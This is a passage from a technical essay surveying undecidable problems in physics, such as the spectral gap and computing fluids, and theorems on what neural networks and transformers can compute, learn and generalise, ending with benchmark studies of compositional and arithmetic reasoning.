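To apply this result to physics, researchers build a model of a physical system that contains a universal computer, one that can run any program. They design the model so that the system has some property exactly when the program halts. A method for predicting that property in every case would solve the halting problem.

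Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single moving particle can simulate a Turing machine, a computer whose head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The digits of one of the particle's coordinates store the symbols on one side of the head, and the digits of another coordinate store those on the other side. Moving the head along the tape shifts the digits, which stretches one coordinate and squeezes the other. Curved mirrors can do the stretching, and flat mirrors can sort the particle's paths according to the symbol the machine has read. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region depends on whether the program halts.

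Almost any question about the long-term future of the particle in Moore's system is undecidable, even for someone who knows exactly where it starts. The lecturer in a Complexity Explorer online course calls this worse than ordinary chaos, where the difficulty comes from not knowing the start exactly. In both the logistic map and Moore's system, an exact starting point is enough to compute the state at any given later time. But in Moore's system, no algorithm can determine in general whether something will *ever* happen.

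A real particle could not store much of the tape. Storing a hundred binary symbols in one coordinate would require distinguishing positions about 10⁻³⁰ of the box's width apart. In a box one metre wide, that distance is a million billion times smaller than an atomic nucleus.

In theory, fluids can also compute, though the flows described here are unrealistic models of real water. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) built a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one with no viscosity, that can simulate any Turing machine. A particle carried by the fluid reaches a given region only if the machine halts. The flow is on a three-dimensional sphere whose geometry they adapted for the purpose. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a later construction in ordinary, infinite space. For flows that change with time, *Turing universality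 of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) gives a construction in a space that may need as many as 10³⁵ dimensions. Terence Tao had proposed building computers out of fluid flows as a way to show that the equations for viscous fluids can break down.

### The spectral gap

Unlike Moore's particle and the computing fluids, which were built to be undecidable, the spectral gap is a quantity that physicists already cared about. It is the difference in energy between a quantum system's ground state, which has the lowest possible energy, and the next energy level. A material is gapped if the gap stays above some fixed amount as the material gets larger, and gapless if the levels merge into a continuous band just above the ground state. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperature depends on whether it is gapped or gapless.

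Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every model whether it is gapped or gapless. They studied particles on a square grid that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. For every whole number n, they gave a rule that makes the grid gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if it does not.

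The construction starts with interactions whose ground state contains the whole history of a computation as a quantum superposition, and adds an energy penalty for the state in which the machine halts. This penalty shrinks as the computation gets longer, so the construction lays the computation over a pattern of tiles that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of ever larger sizes, and a copy of the machine runs along one edge of each square. If the machine halts, it halts in a fixed share of the squares, and the penalties add up in proportion to the area. Finally, the construction couples all this to a known gapless system and adds one extra state with zero energy. If the machine halts, the penalties raise all other states well above the extra one, leaving a gap. Otherwise, the gapless system's continuous band of energies stays at the bottom of the spectrum, and there is no gap.

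Physicists usually simulate small grids, then larger ones, and extrapolate. This method fails for some of the models used to prove that the spectral gap problem is undecidable. They look gapless up to an enormous grid size and then suddenly develop a gap, and no algorithm can calculate that size in general. A neural network trained on the smaller grids would be misled, and so would a physicist looking at the same results.

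Researchers dispute how much this matters for real materials. Cubitt and his co-authors called their own models highly artificial and did not know whether small changes would spoil the result. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) showed that small changes do spoil it in a later version, which places particles in a line rather than on a grid. That version uses markers to divide the line into segments, and it relies on an exact cancellation between the markers' energy penalties and bonuses. What remains after the cancellation shrinks at least exponentially with the length of the segment. Any fixed extra penalty per marker, however small, eventually outweighs this remainder, and checking chains up to a certain finite length is then enough to determine whether there is a spectral gap. It is unclear whether the grid version is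 as fragile, because its tiles hold the pattern in place much more rigidly.

Another natural example of the difficulty is the kagome magnet, a lattice of triangles that meet at their corners. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence that it has a spectral gap, but later ones found signs that it does not. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, studied the gap of an infinite material without edges. They found an algorithm that gives ever tighter upper bounds on this gap for any such model. They also proved that no general algorithm can give lower bounds that converge to it, or determine how close an upper bound is to the true value. Although the general problem is undecidable, they proved that the kagome magnet's gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours.

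### A wave with a non-computable height

In all these models, a program can follow the system for as long as one likes. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that computability can fail more directly, using the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions. They found a starting wave whose height a program can calculate anywhere, to any accuracy. The equation determines how the wave evolves, but at a certain point and time its height is a number that no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy.

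In a simplified version, suppose the wave starts at rest, travels at speed 1, and has an initial height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from the centre. The height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t·f′(t), where f′ is the slope of the starting wave. At time 1 this is f(1) + f′(1), so the initial slope at distance 1 affects the height at the centre.

The construction then numbers all possible programs and builds the starting wave out of ripples. If program k halts after n steps, it adds a ripple near distance 1, with a slope of 2⁻ᵏ at that distance and a height of at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾. To calculate the starting height to a given accuracy, it is enough to run the programs for a limited time, because those that halt later add almost nothing to the height. They still add 2⁻ᵏ to the slope, however late they halt. The slope at distance 1 is therefore the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all programs that halt,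 and its binary digits show which ones do. A program that could calculate this slope would solve the halting problem.

The usual objection to this example is that no physical wave starts this way. The starting wave needs infinitely many ripples, each finer than the last, and in water they would soon be smaller than a molecule. Even Penrose thought it was not smooth enough for a realistic field. Pour-El and Richards later showed that the problem disappears if one measures errors in the wave by their energy instead of by height at each point. A real detector takes an average over a small region, and a program can calculate that average. The example therefore shows that whether a wave is computable depends on how one measures accuracy, and it gives little reason to expect an instrument to produce a non-computable reading.

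### General methods, single cases and people with pencils

An undecidable problem has infinitely many cases. For any one material, either a program that just prints "gapped" or one that just prints "gapless" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which. Physicists have settled many cases by proof. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia note that physicists have completely solved one simple class of chains of two-level particles.

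Because the problem is undecidable, for some materials the axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap. If the axioms were enough to prove the right answer for every material, an exhaustive search through proofs would always find it, and the problem would be decidable. Cubitt and colleagues cannot identify these materials and have no evidence that any famous open problem concerns one of them.

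These results apply to people as well as to neural networks. Turing arrived at his machine by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. The physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the results "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". People could escape these limits only if they had mathematical insight that no machine can match, which Lucas and Penrose believed they do. Anyone who argues from undecidability that a neural network cannot do physics therefore has to explain why the argument does not also apply to physicists.

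Mathematicians can still prove theorems about systems whose behaviour they cannot predict in general. For example, the energy of Moore's particle is conserved on every path, although nobody can predict in general where the particle will end up. Mathematicians have also used undecidability to answer other questions. Physicists have two ways of describing a pair of separated quantum laboratories, and for years they did not know whether the two always give the same predictions. If they did, an algorithm could approximate the best possible score in certain cooperative games as closely as desired, using one description to compute upper bounds and the other to compute lower bounds. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in every case, so the two descriptions must sometimes give different predictions. The result also answered Connes' embedding problem, a well-known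 question in pure mathematics.

### Does undecidability show that the universe is not a computation?

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that no algorithmic theory of physics can be complete. It assumes that a final theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system with a finite list of axioms, from which even space and time emerge. The theory would have to be consistent, express arithmetic and account for all physical phenomena. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language would have no proof, and by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, it could not define truth for its own statements. The paper concludes that a complete theory needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which it represents by adding a truth predicate, a label that marks the true statements and that no program could generate. Since any simulation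 would be an algorithm, it also concludes that the idea that we live in one is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a theory can prove to what a program can run. Redden (2025) illustrates this in *Provability vs. Execution* with the Game of Life. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, yet a cheap computer can run any finite pattern for any number of generations. It can work out each generation without solving the undecidable problem. In the same way, a program could in principle produce a universe whose inhabitants could not prove everything about it.

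The argument by Faizal and colleagues works only if some unprovable statement affects what happens. They say that Gödel sentences correspond to facts such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, but they do not show how, and Gödel's own sentence is about whole numbers. They also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin as saying that a theory can neither prove nor refute any sufficiently complex statement. The theorem is about proving that a particular string of symbols is complex. Some complex statements are easy to prove, such as the statement that a long random string is equal to itself.

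Faizal and colleagues also cite the undecidable problems that physicists have found, including the spectral gap, as empirical support for the truth predicate. But as Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out, undecidability is a property of the mathematical model rather than the material. It always depends on something infinite, such as infinitely many particles or infinite precision. A physicist who measures a piece of material gets a definite value, and a long enough calculation could in principle find the same value for a finite model. Faizal and colleagues rely on the argument of Lucas and Penrose to explain how people could grasp truths that no algorithm reaches, so their explanation has the same problems as that argument.

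*The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) objects that "non-algorithmic understanding" fills a gap in knowledge with something undefined. This objection is slightly unfair to the mathematics, since one can define the set of all true statements of arithmetic. But no program can list that set, and Faizal and colleagues give no method a physicist could use to check whether a statement belongs to it.

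Redden correctly argues that ruling out a simulation would require showing that nature does something no Turing machine can do. But he also cites the Church–Turing thesis as a reason why no such process is known to be possible. That thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules, so it does not establish what nature can do. An experiment alone could not settle the question either, because a program can print any finite list of measurements. The best evidence would be a well-tested theory that gives non-computable results from realistic starting conditions, and the wave described by Pour-El and Richards does not meet that standard.

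## Theorems on what neural networks can compute and learn

A neural network running on a digital computer is an algorithm, so no network can solve the halting problem or determine for every material whether it has a spectral gap. Theorems about neural networks set narrower limits. Some concern whether any weights exist that compute a given function, some concern how much a network can compute before it has to answer, and some concern whether training will find the right weights. A problem can be within one of these limits and beyond another. For example, a network of about twenty neurons can follow some rules that ordinary training has almost no chance of finding.

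### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function. Such a network computes

N(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_m σ(w_m·x + b_m),

where x is the list of inputs, m is the number of neurons, σ is the simple fixed function that each neuron applies, and the other symbols are weights. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then for some m there are weights that keep N(x) within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that almost any σ will do, provided it is not a polynomial.

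A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With one input, the graph of N is then a chain of straight pieces, and each neuron adds a bend. Kepler's third law, in the units used earlier, gives a period of T = 2πa^(3/2). For orbits with a between 1 and 4, a chain of 24 pieces of equal width joining points on this curve stays within 0.01 of it.

Beyond a = 4, the last piece continues in a straight line, so it gives the wrong period at a = 9, as the straight-line emulator did. Adding a million pieces between 1 and 4 would barely help. The theorem covers only the region where someone has fitted the function.

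The theorem also puts no useful limit on m. For a function of ten variables, a grid with 24 divisions per variable has about 63 trillion cells. Growth of this kind is unavoidable if the function is known only to be smooth, so a network of practical size is enough only if the function has some further structure. The theorem doesn't provide a way to get the weights from data either. The chain of 24 pieces was easy to build because the formula for T was already known, whereas a scientist would be trying to find that formula.

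A language model with a calculator does not need to approximate a^(3/2), but it must still choose the right command, and the universal approximation theorem is no evidence that it will. The theorem also applies only to functions with a fixed number of inputs, while mathematical problems vary in length.

### Turing-complete networks

A device is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in at every step, are Turing-complete. One fixed network of 886 neurons is enough. Like Moore's particle, it stores its tape in the digits of a number. A neuron holds a string of bits as a base-4 fraction, with bit 0 written as the digit 1 and bit 1 as the digit 3. To add a bit, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove one, it multiplies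 by 4 and subtracts the leading digit.

Each stored bit takes up two binary digits of precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53, so it can hold only 26 bits of the tape. A recurrent network with fixed precision has only finitely many states, so it is not Turing-complete. Siegelmann and Sontag also found that networks whose weights are arbitrary real numbers could compute things that Turing machines cannot. The digits of one weight could encode the answers to the halting problem, although nobody could set such a weight, let alone find it by training.

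Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete if there is no limit on how much output they can write before answering. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, point out that the early proofs relied on assumptions such as infinite precision. An external memory removes the need for infinite precision. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model, with its weights unchanged, could run a universal Turing machine when connected to a memory it could read and write.

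A model that can save files is therefore Turing-complete in the same sense as a laptop, as long as it has enough storage. This standard is easy to meet. Schuurmans' machine has 15 states and two symbols, so it needs only 30 rules, and following them takes no mathematical ability.

### One pass through a transformer

Turing-completeness proofs assume unlimited time, but a transformer that must answer immediately gets one pass through a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists study this restriction using circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant, however long the input, and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

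Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose numbers have a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, one layer at a time. Attention takes weighted averages over the positions in the text, and threshold circuits of constant depth can do the additions, multiplications and divisions this needs. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth of the circuit is also fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

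The shallowness comes from the same parallel design that makes transformers fast to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) later proved the same bound for S4 and Mamba, two designs that look recurrent and that people had hoped would do better.

*Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) notes that TC⁰ includes adding or multiplying any number of whole numbers, and dividing one by another. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at such tasks, summing many numbers and multiplying large ones. He quotes the passage in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and adds that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. The TC⁰ bound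 cannot explain the failures he described, because TC⁰ circuits can do that arithmetic.

### Five cups and n swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2. Where does each cup end up?

A single pass cannot follow the cups one swap at a time if there are more swaps than layers, but it can combine swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. The last two move the cup in 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 4 and the one in 4 to 1. Combining these gives the final order, D C E B A. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, n, while the number of layers stays fixed.

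With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, and a constant-depth circuit can count them. The problem also reduces to a few stages of counting with three or four cups, but not with five, for the same algebraic reason that equations of degree five have no general formula using only arithmetic and roots.

David Barrington showed in 1989 that rearranging five cups can evaluate any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a rearrangement P stands for a statement being true, and leaving the cups alone stands for its being false. Another rearrangement, Q, does the same for a second statement. To compute "and", one carries out the first statement's move, then the second's, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. The cups return to their original order if either statement is false, but end in a new order if both are true and P and Q are chosen well. This new rearrangement can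 then stand for "true" in a larger formula, and the steps can be nested to any depth. With four cups or fewer, deep enough nesting always returns the cups to their original order.

Tracking five cups is therefore as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed transformer can track five cups in a single pass through sequences of every length. Merrill and colleagues showed that the same holds for following a chess game from a list that gives only each move's start and end squares. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extended the result to objects moving in a video. A recurrent network can track the cups through sequences of any length by storing their current order and updating it after each swap. According to *Learning State-Tracking from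 Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), four numbers are enough to store the order.

The claim that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different is still a conjecture. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. Even less has been proved about circuits that may have an unrelated design for every input length. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) compares retraining a larger model to moving to a new circuit of this kind. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) said in an April talk that it was a big open problem whether such circuits can solve every problem even in NEXP, a vast class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

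The AI proofs of late 2026 have not settled this. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic calculation, but Fortnow explains that the method does not carry over to ordinary complexity classes (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Wide belief in a conjecture also does little to guarantee that it is true. Since 1999 researchers had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis, a lower bound on the time any algorithm needs to solve a basic problem in logic, but in October OpenAI proved it false (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

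Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out very little at realistic lengths. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 60-layer transformer could combine 2³⁰ swaps, about a billion, in one pass. Existing models fall far short of that. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a 27-billion-weight model on sequences of rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 right when there were two rearrangements, and it usually copied the latest one as its answer. Lee rightly says that the theorem does not establish the cause of such errors. Weights that can handle two rearrangements certainly exist, but training had not produced them.

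### Writing down each order

A model that is allowed to write out steps before it answers can list the order after every swap: C B A D E, then C B E D A, C D E B A and D C E B A. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the work per line doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. The number of passes grows with n, so the fixed depth of each pass is no longer a limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can simulate t steps of any Turing machine, for t up to some power of the input length. Each token records what the machine has just written and which way its head moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up all the moves to find which square the head is on, then looks for the most recent token that records a write to that square.

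Matching positions is difficult because averaging over a text gives the transformer counts only as fractions. A count of 3 may appear as 3/7 at one place and 3/12 at another, and the transformer has to treat both as 3. Merrill and Sabharwal pair the first fraction with 1/7 and the second with 1/12, then rescale each pair to a standard length. Both pairs become the same vector, so attention can match them.

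The computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it writes. For an input of length n, about log n tokens add little. With a number proportional to n, it can track any system that has finitely many states, including the five cups. With a number that can grow as any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The constructions assume an idealised form of attention, a small change to the usual design, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with a related result that needs only fixed precision.

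In Lee's experiments, the 27-billion-weight model got 96 of 100 two-step sequences right when it wrote out its reasoning. It made no mistakes at 8, 16 or 32 steps, but at 256 it got only one of four sequences right. Lee also gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps among five people, and told them not to run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five, and four other models solved none. The median length of Sonnet's reasoning was 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, which is close to growing in proportion to the number of swaps, as in the theorem.

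Then Lee asked models only to list the swaps, and an ordinary program applied them in order. Eight models, including the much older gpt-4.1-mini, got every 1,000-swap document right, and Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10. A simple text-matching program did as well on these documents, which all used the same sentence pattern. The TC⁰ bound hardly matters in practice for a task like this if the model can call such a program. The model still has to read each swap correctly, because one misreading generally makes every later state wrong.

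A proof checker can test a proposed proof quickly, but if P ≠ NP, as most complexity theorists believe, no polynomial-time method can find a short proof whenever one exists. Adding a polynomial-length chain of thought or a proof checker does not remove this limit, which applies to methods that must succeed in every case. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

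### What training can find

All the results so far concern weights that somebody could choose by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions do not show that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well.

Suppose a panel has 40 switches, and a lamp lights when an odd number of 20 particular switches are on, but the learner isn't told which 20. A network with about twenty neurons can compute the rule, but there are 138 billion ways to choose the 20 switches. A guess that gets 19 of them right predicts the lamp correctly for exactly half of all settings, the same as a guess that gets none right. Ordinary training improves the weights gradually, and here it gets almost no signal that it is close to the right rule.

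Another method, elimination, solves the puzzle easily. Each observation of the lamp gives an equation in the unknown switches, and a few lines of code will almost certainly find them from about 50 random observations. A model with access to Python could do this if it recognised the problem. Writing out steps can also help. Noam Wies and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks can learn such rules efficiently when the training examples include the intermediate results, because each step is then simple to learn. But somebody has to supply the steps, or the model has to discover them by trial and error.

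Other theorems concern optimisation. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that even for one shallow network, no algorithm can compute the weights that minimise the training error. This matters less than it seems, because quite different weights can give nearly the same function. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) is about the function, and proves that for many simple classification problems, training with a fixed network layout gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. Tiny changes to the input can change an unstable network's answer.

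### The barrier of Colbrook, Antun and Hansen

Stephen Smale's list of mathematical problems for the 21st century ends with the question "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" (quoted in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, 2019). *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), by Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, gives a partial answer.

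The problem is to recover an unknown signal x from measurements y = Ax, possibly with noise. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so many signals fit the data. A standard method chooses one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which favours signals with many zeros. The network is meant to map y to that signal. The algorithm that computes the network can obtain A and the training examples to any desired accuracy, but never exactly.

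Colbrook and his co-authors proved that, for any whole numbers K above 2 and L above 0, there are classes of such problems in which every problem has an accurate network, but no algorithm can compute networks correct to K digits with a probability above one half. This holds even for algorithms that use random numbers, and even though the problems are well behaved by the usual measures of sensitivity to error. Some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed number of training examples is always enough for this. An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with at most L examples.

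A case with two unknowns shows how this can happen. Let the measurement be y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with both coefficients positive, and minimise |x₁| + |x₂|. If a₁ is larger, the solution is x₁ = y/a₁ and x₂ = 0. If a₂ is larger, it is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y/a₂. In either case a network that does one multiplication is perfect. Now suppose an algorithm reads the coefficients digit by digit and finds 1.000… for both. They may really be equal, so it has to stop at some point and output a network. But the digits it has not read could make either coefficient slightly larger. For y = 1 the correct answer would then be very close to (1, 0) or to (0, 1), and any single output is at least about 0.7 away from one of them. (The training examples in the theorem also come from approximate versions of the problem, so they do not reveal which coefficient is larger.)

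The theorem covers optimisation problems used to reconstruct medical images from few measurements and to select relevant variables in statistics. It does not cover orbits, weather forecasts or proofs. Its classes of problems are worst cases constructed for the proof, and the same paper gives conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), on CT and similar imaging, likewise describes this line of work as showing that such networks can be computed under some conditions but not others.

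The barrier applies to any method of finding the solution from the same data, not only to neural networks. The user can sometimes avoid it by accepting a point whose total is close to the smallest possible. In the example above, (½, ½) is such a point, even when it is far from the true solution. Tools help if the coefficients are known exactly, for example as fractions, because software can then compare them. If the coefficients come from an instrument, a proof checker cannot supply the missing digits, but it can certify the cases where the known digits are enough to determine the answer.

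### No free lunch

A learner also has to go beyond the examples it has seen. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible functions. Suppose a yes-or-no rule applies to eight objects and the learner has seen the answers for five. The other three can have 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. Whatever the learner predicts for one of these three objects, four of the eight combinations agree with it. On average it therefore gets 1.5 of the three right, whether it follows a pattern in the first five answers or predicts the opposite.

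The average gives every function the same weight, and nearly all of them have no pattern. If planetary periods followed such a function, astronomers could infer nothing about the period at a = 2.1 from the period at a = 2. The theorem shows that any learner, including a person, needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others, and that the bias has to suit the world. It does not show that networks cannot learn physics. A proof checker needs no such bias because it makes no guesses about unseen cases, so a model can search for a proof using unreliable guesses without making the checked proof any less reliable.

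Once the possible rules are limited, a guarantee becomes available. If a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it fits m random examples perfectly is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying by the number of rules, H, bounds the chance that any bad rule survives, and

m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough to keep that chance below δ. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If one of them fits about 1.1 million random examples perfectly, it is at least 99% accurate with 99% confidence. This holds only for new cases drawn from the same source as the examples.

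By the same formula, a network with a trillion weights would need about 10¹⁵ examples. Large models generalise usefully from far fewer, so the calculation leaves out whatever makes them work. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that networks are unusual objects of study because mathematics and code specify them completely, yet theory predicts little about trained ones. The functions they compute are too complicated, and their training data too messy, to meet the assumptions that make proofs possible, and most of what researchers know about them comes from experiments.

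## Controlled tests of step-by-step mathematical reasoning

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought always has such symmetries, a property they called systematicity. In their explanation, the mind builds thoughts from parts, as a language builds sentences from words, so the same parts and rules produce both thoughts. Similarly, a pupil who has learned long multiplication can apply it to any digits in any order. Neural networks, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called connectionist, did not work on such parts, so a designer could build a network that handled only one of the two sentences as easily as one that handled both.

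*Systematicity redux* presents the systematicity challenge as a dilemma. Neural networks are an inadequate theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, and they are not an alternative to a language of thought if they explain it by implementing one. The second possibility matters to psychologists, but a network that implements a symbol system can still do mathematics.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with a way to store structure in numbers that do not correspond to separate parts. In a simplified version, John is the pair (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3). For each sentence, the network stores the sum of the lover's and the loved one's pairs, and the lover's pair minus the loved one's. "John loves Mary" becomes (3, 4) and (1, −2), while "Mary loves John" becomes (3, 4) and (−1, 2). Adding the two stored pairs and halving gives the lover's pair, and subtracting the second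 from the first and halving gives the loved one's. None of the four numbers stands for John, but the network can represent both sentences and tell them apart.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such a network can be systematic but does not have to be, so it does not explain why people always are. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other networks proposed as answers and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Neither side denied that suitable weights exist, but experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds them. The experiments from 2017 to 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so their scores don't describe current models, but people still base arguments on them.

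### Commands in a made-up language

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a test called SCAN in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It has about 20,000 commands in a tiny language, and a network has to write out the actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch and tested them on commands left out of training. When they picked the test commands at random, the best accuracy was 99.8%. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best accuracy fell to 20.8%. In another test, the training data included "walk twice", "run twice" and many similar commands, but "jump" only on its own. The best network got 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right.

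*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that these networks had learned a real regularity, since "jump" always stood alone in the training data. The data fitted both this rule and the one people expect, so SCAN tested the networks' inductive bias rather than what a network can compute. A network in the same paper that handles the meanings of words separately from their order did much better. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, also improved on the recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully learned any of the rules.

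*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that a high score on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalisation. It reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not always do well on the reversed version.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in Nature that a standard transformer could generalise systematically if it was trained to practise the skill. They trained it on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules. In one, a few examples showed that "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant doing something three times, and the network had to work out what "dax fep" meant. It got about 82% of answers right on new puzzles, compared with 81% for 25 human volunteers. A version for SCAN made almost no mistakes on the "jump" test but still failed on longer sequences of actions. This refutes the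 claim that such networks cannot generalise systematically, but Fodor could reply that the systematicity came from the training, not the network's design.

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that broke commands from the SCAN test into parts, and it got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including the one with longer sequences. SCAN had been public for years, so the model might have seen some of it in training.

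### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested language models on multiplying large numbers, which takes many small steps of the same few kinds. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 59% of products right for pairs of three-digit numbers and 4% for pairs of four-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues also trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but nearly always failed on larger numbers, even when its training data included the step-by-step working.

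Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen before. This fits the finding that wrong answers often had the right last digit, since the last digit of 786 × 247 depends only on 6 × 7. They also argued that small errors accumulate as a calculation gets longer. But a model that had learned the method and made occasional slips would lose accuracy gradually as the numbers got longer. GPT-3's sudden failure just beyond the sizes it was trained on is therefore better evidence that it had not learned the general method.

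Later models do better at multiplication without tools, but they still fail when the numbers are long enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit numbers, while smaller models collapsed at four digits and every model failed at 15. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 products of single digits, and for 15 digits it takes 225. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate per product and gets half the eight-digit problems right, it should get only about 9% right at 15 digits. Failure at 15 digits is therefore roughly consistent with a model that uses the correct method but makes a mistake in about 1% of the products.

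Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suspected that models make errors because they lose track of which digit they are working on, and tested this by changing the prompt. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and every digit had a label for its place. Flash did better with this prompt than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain one. The result shows that Flash's scores on the plain prompt understated its ability, but it does not prove that the labels made the difference, because the new prompt also supplied a method.

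### Changing the details of school problems

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school word problems, so models may have seen the answers in training. To check for this, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of its problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

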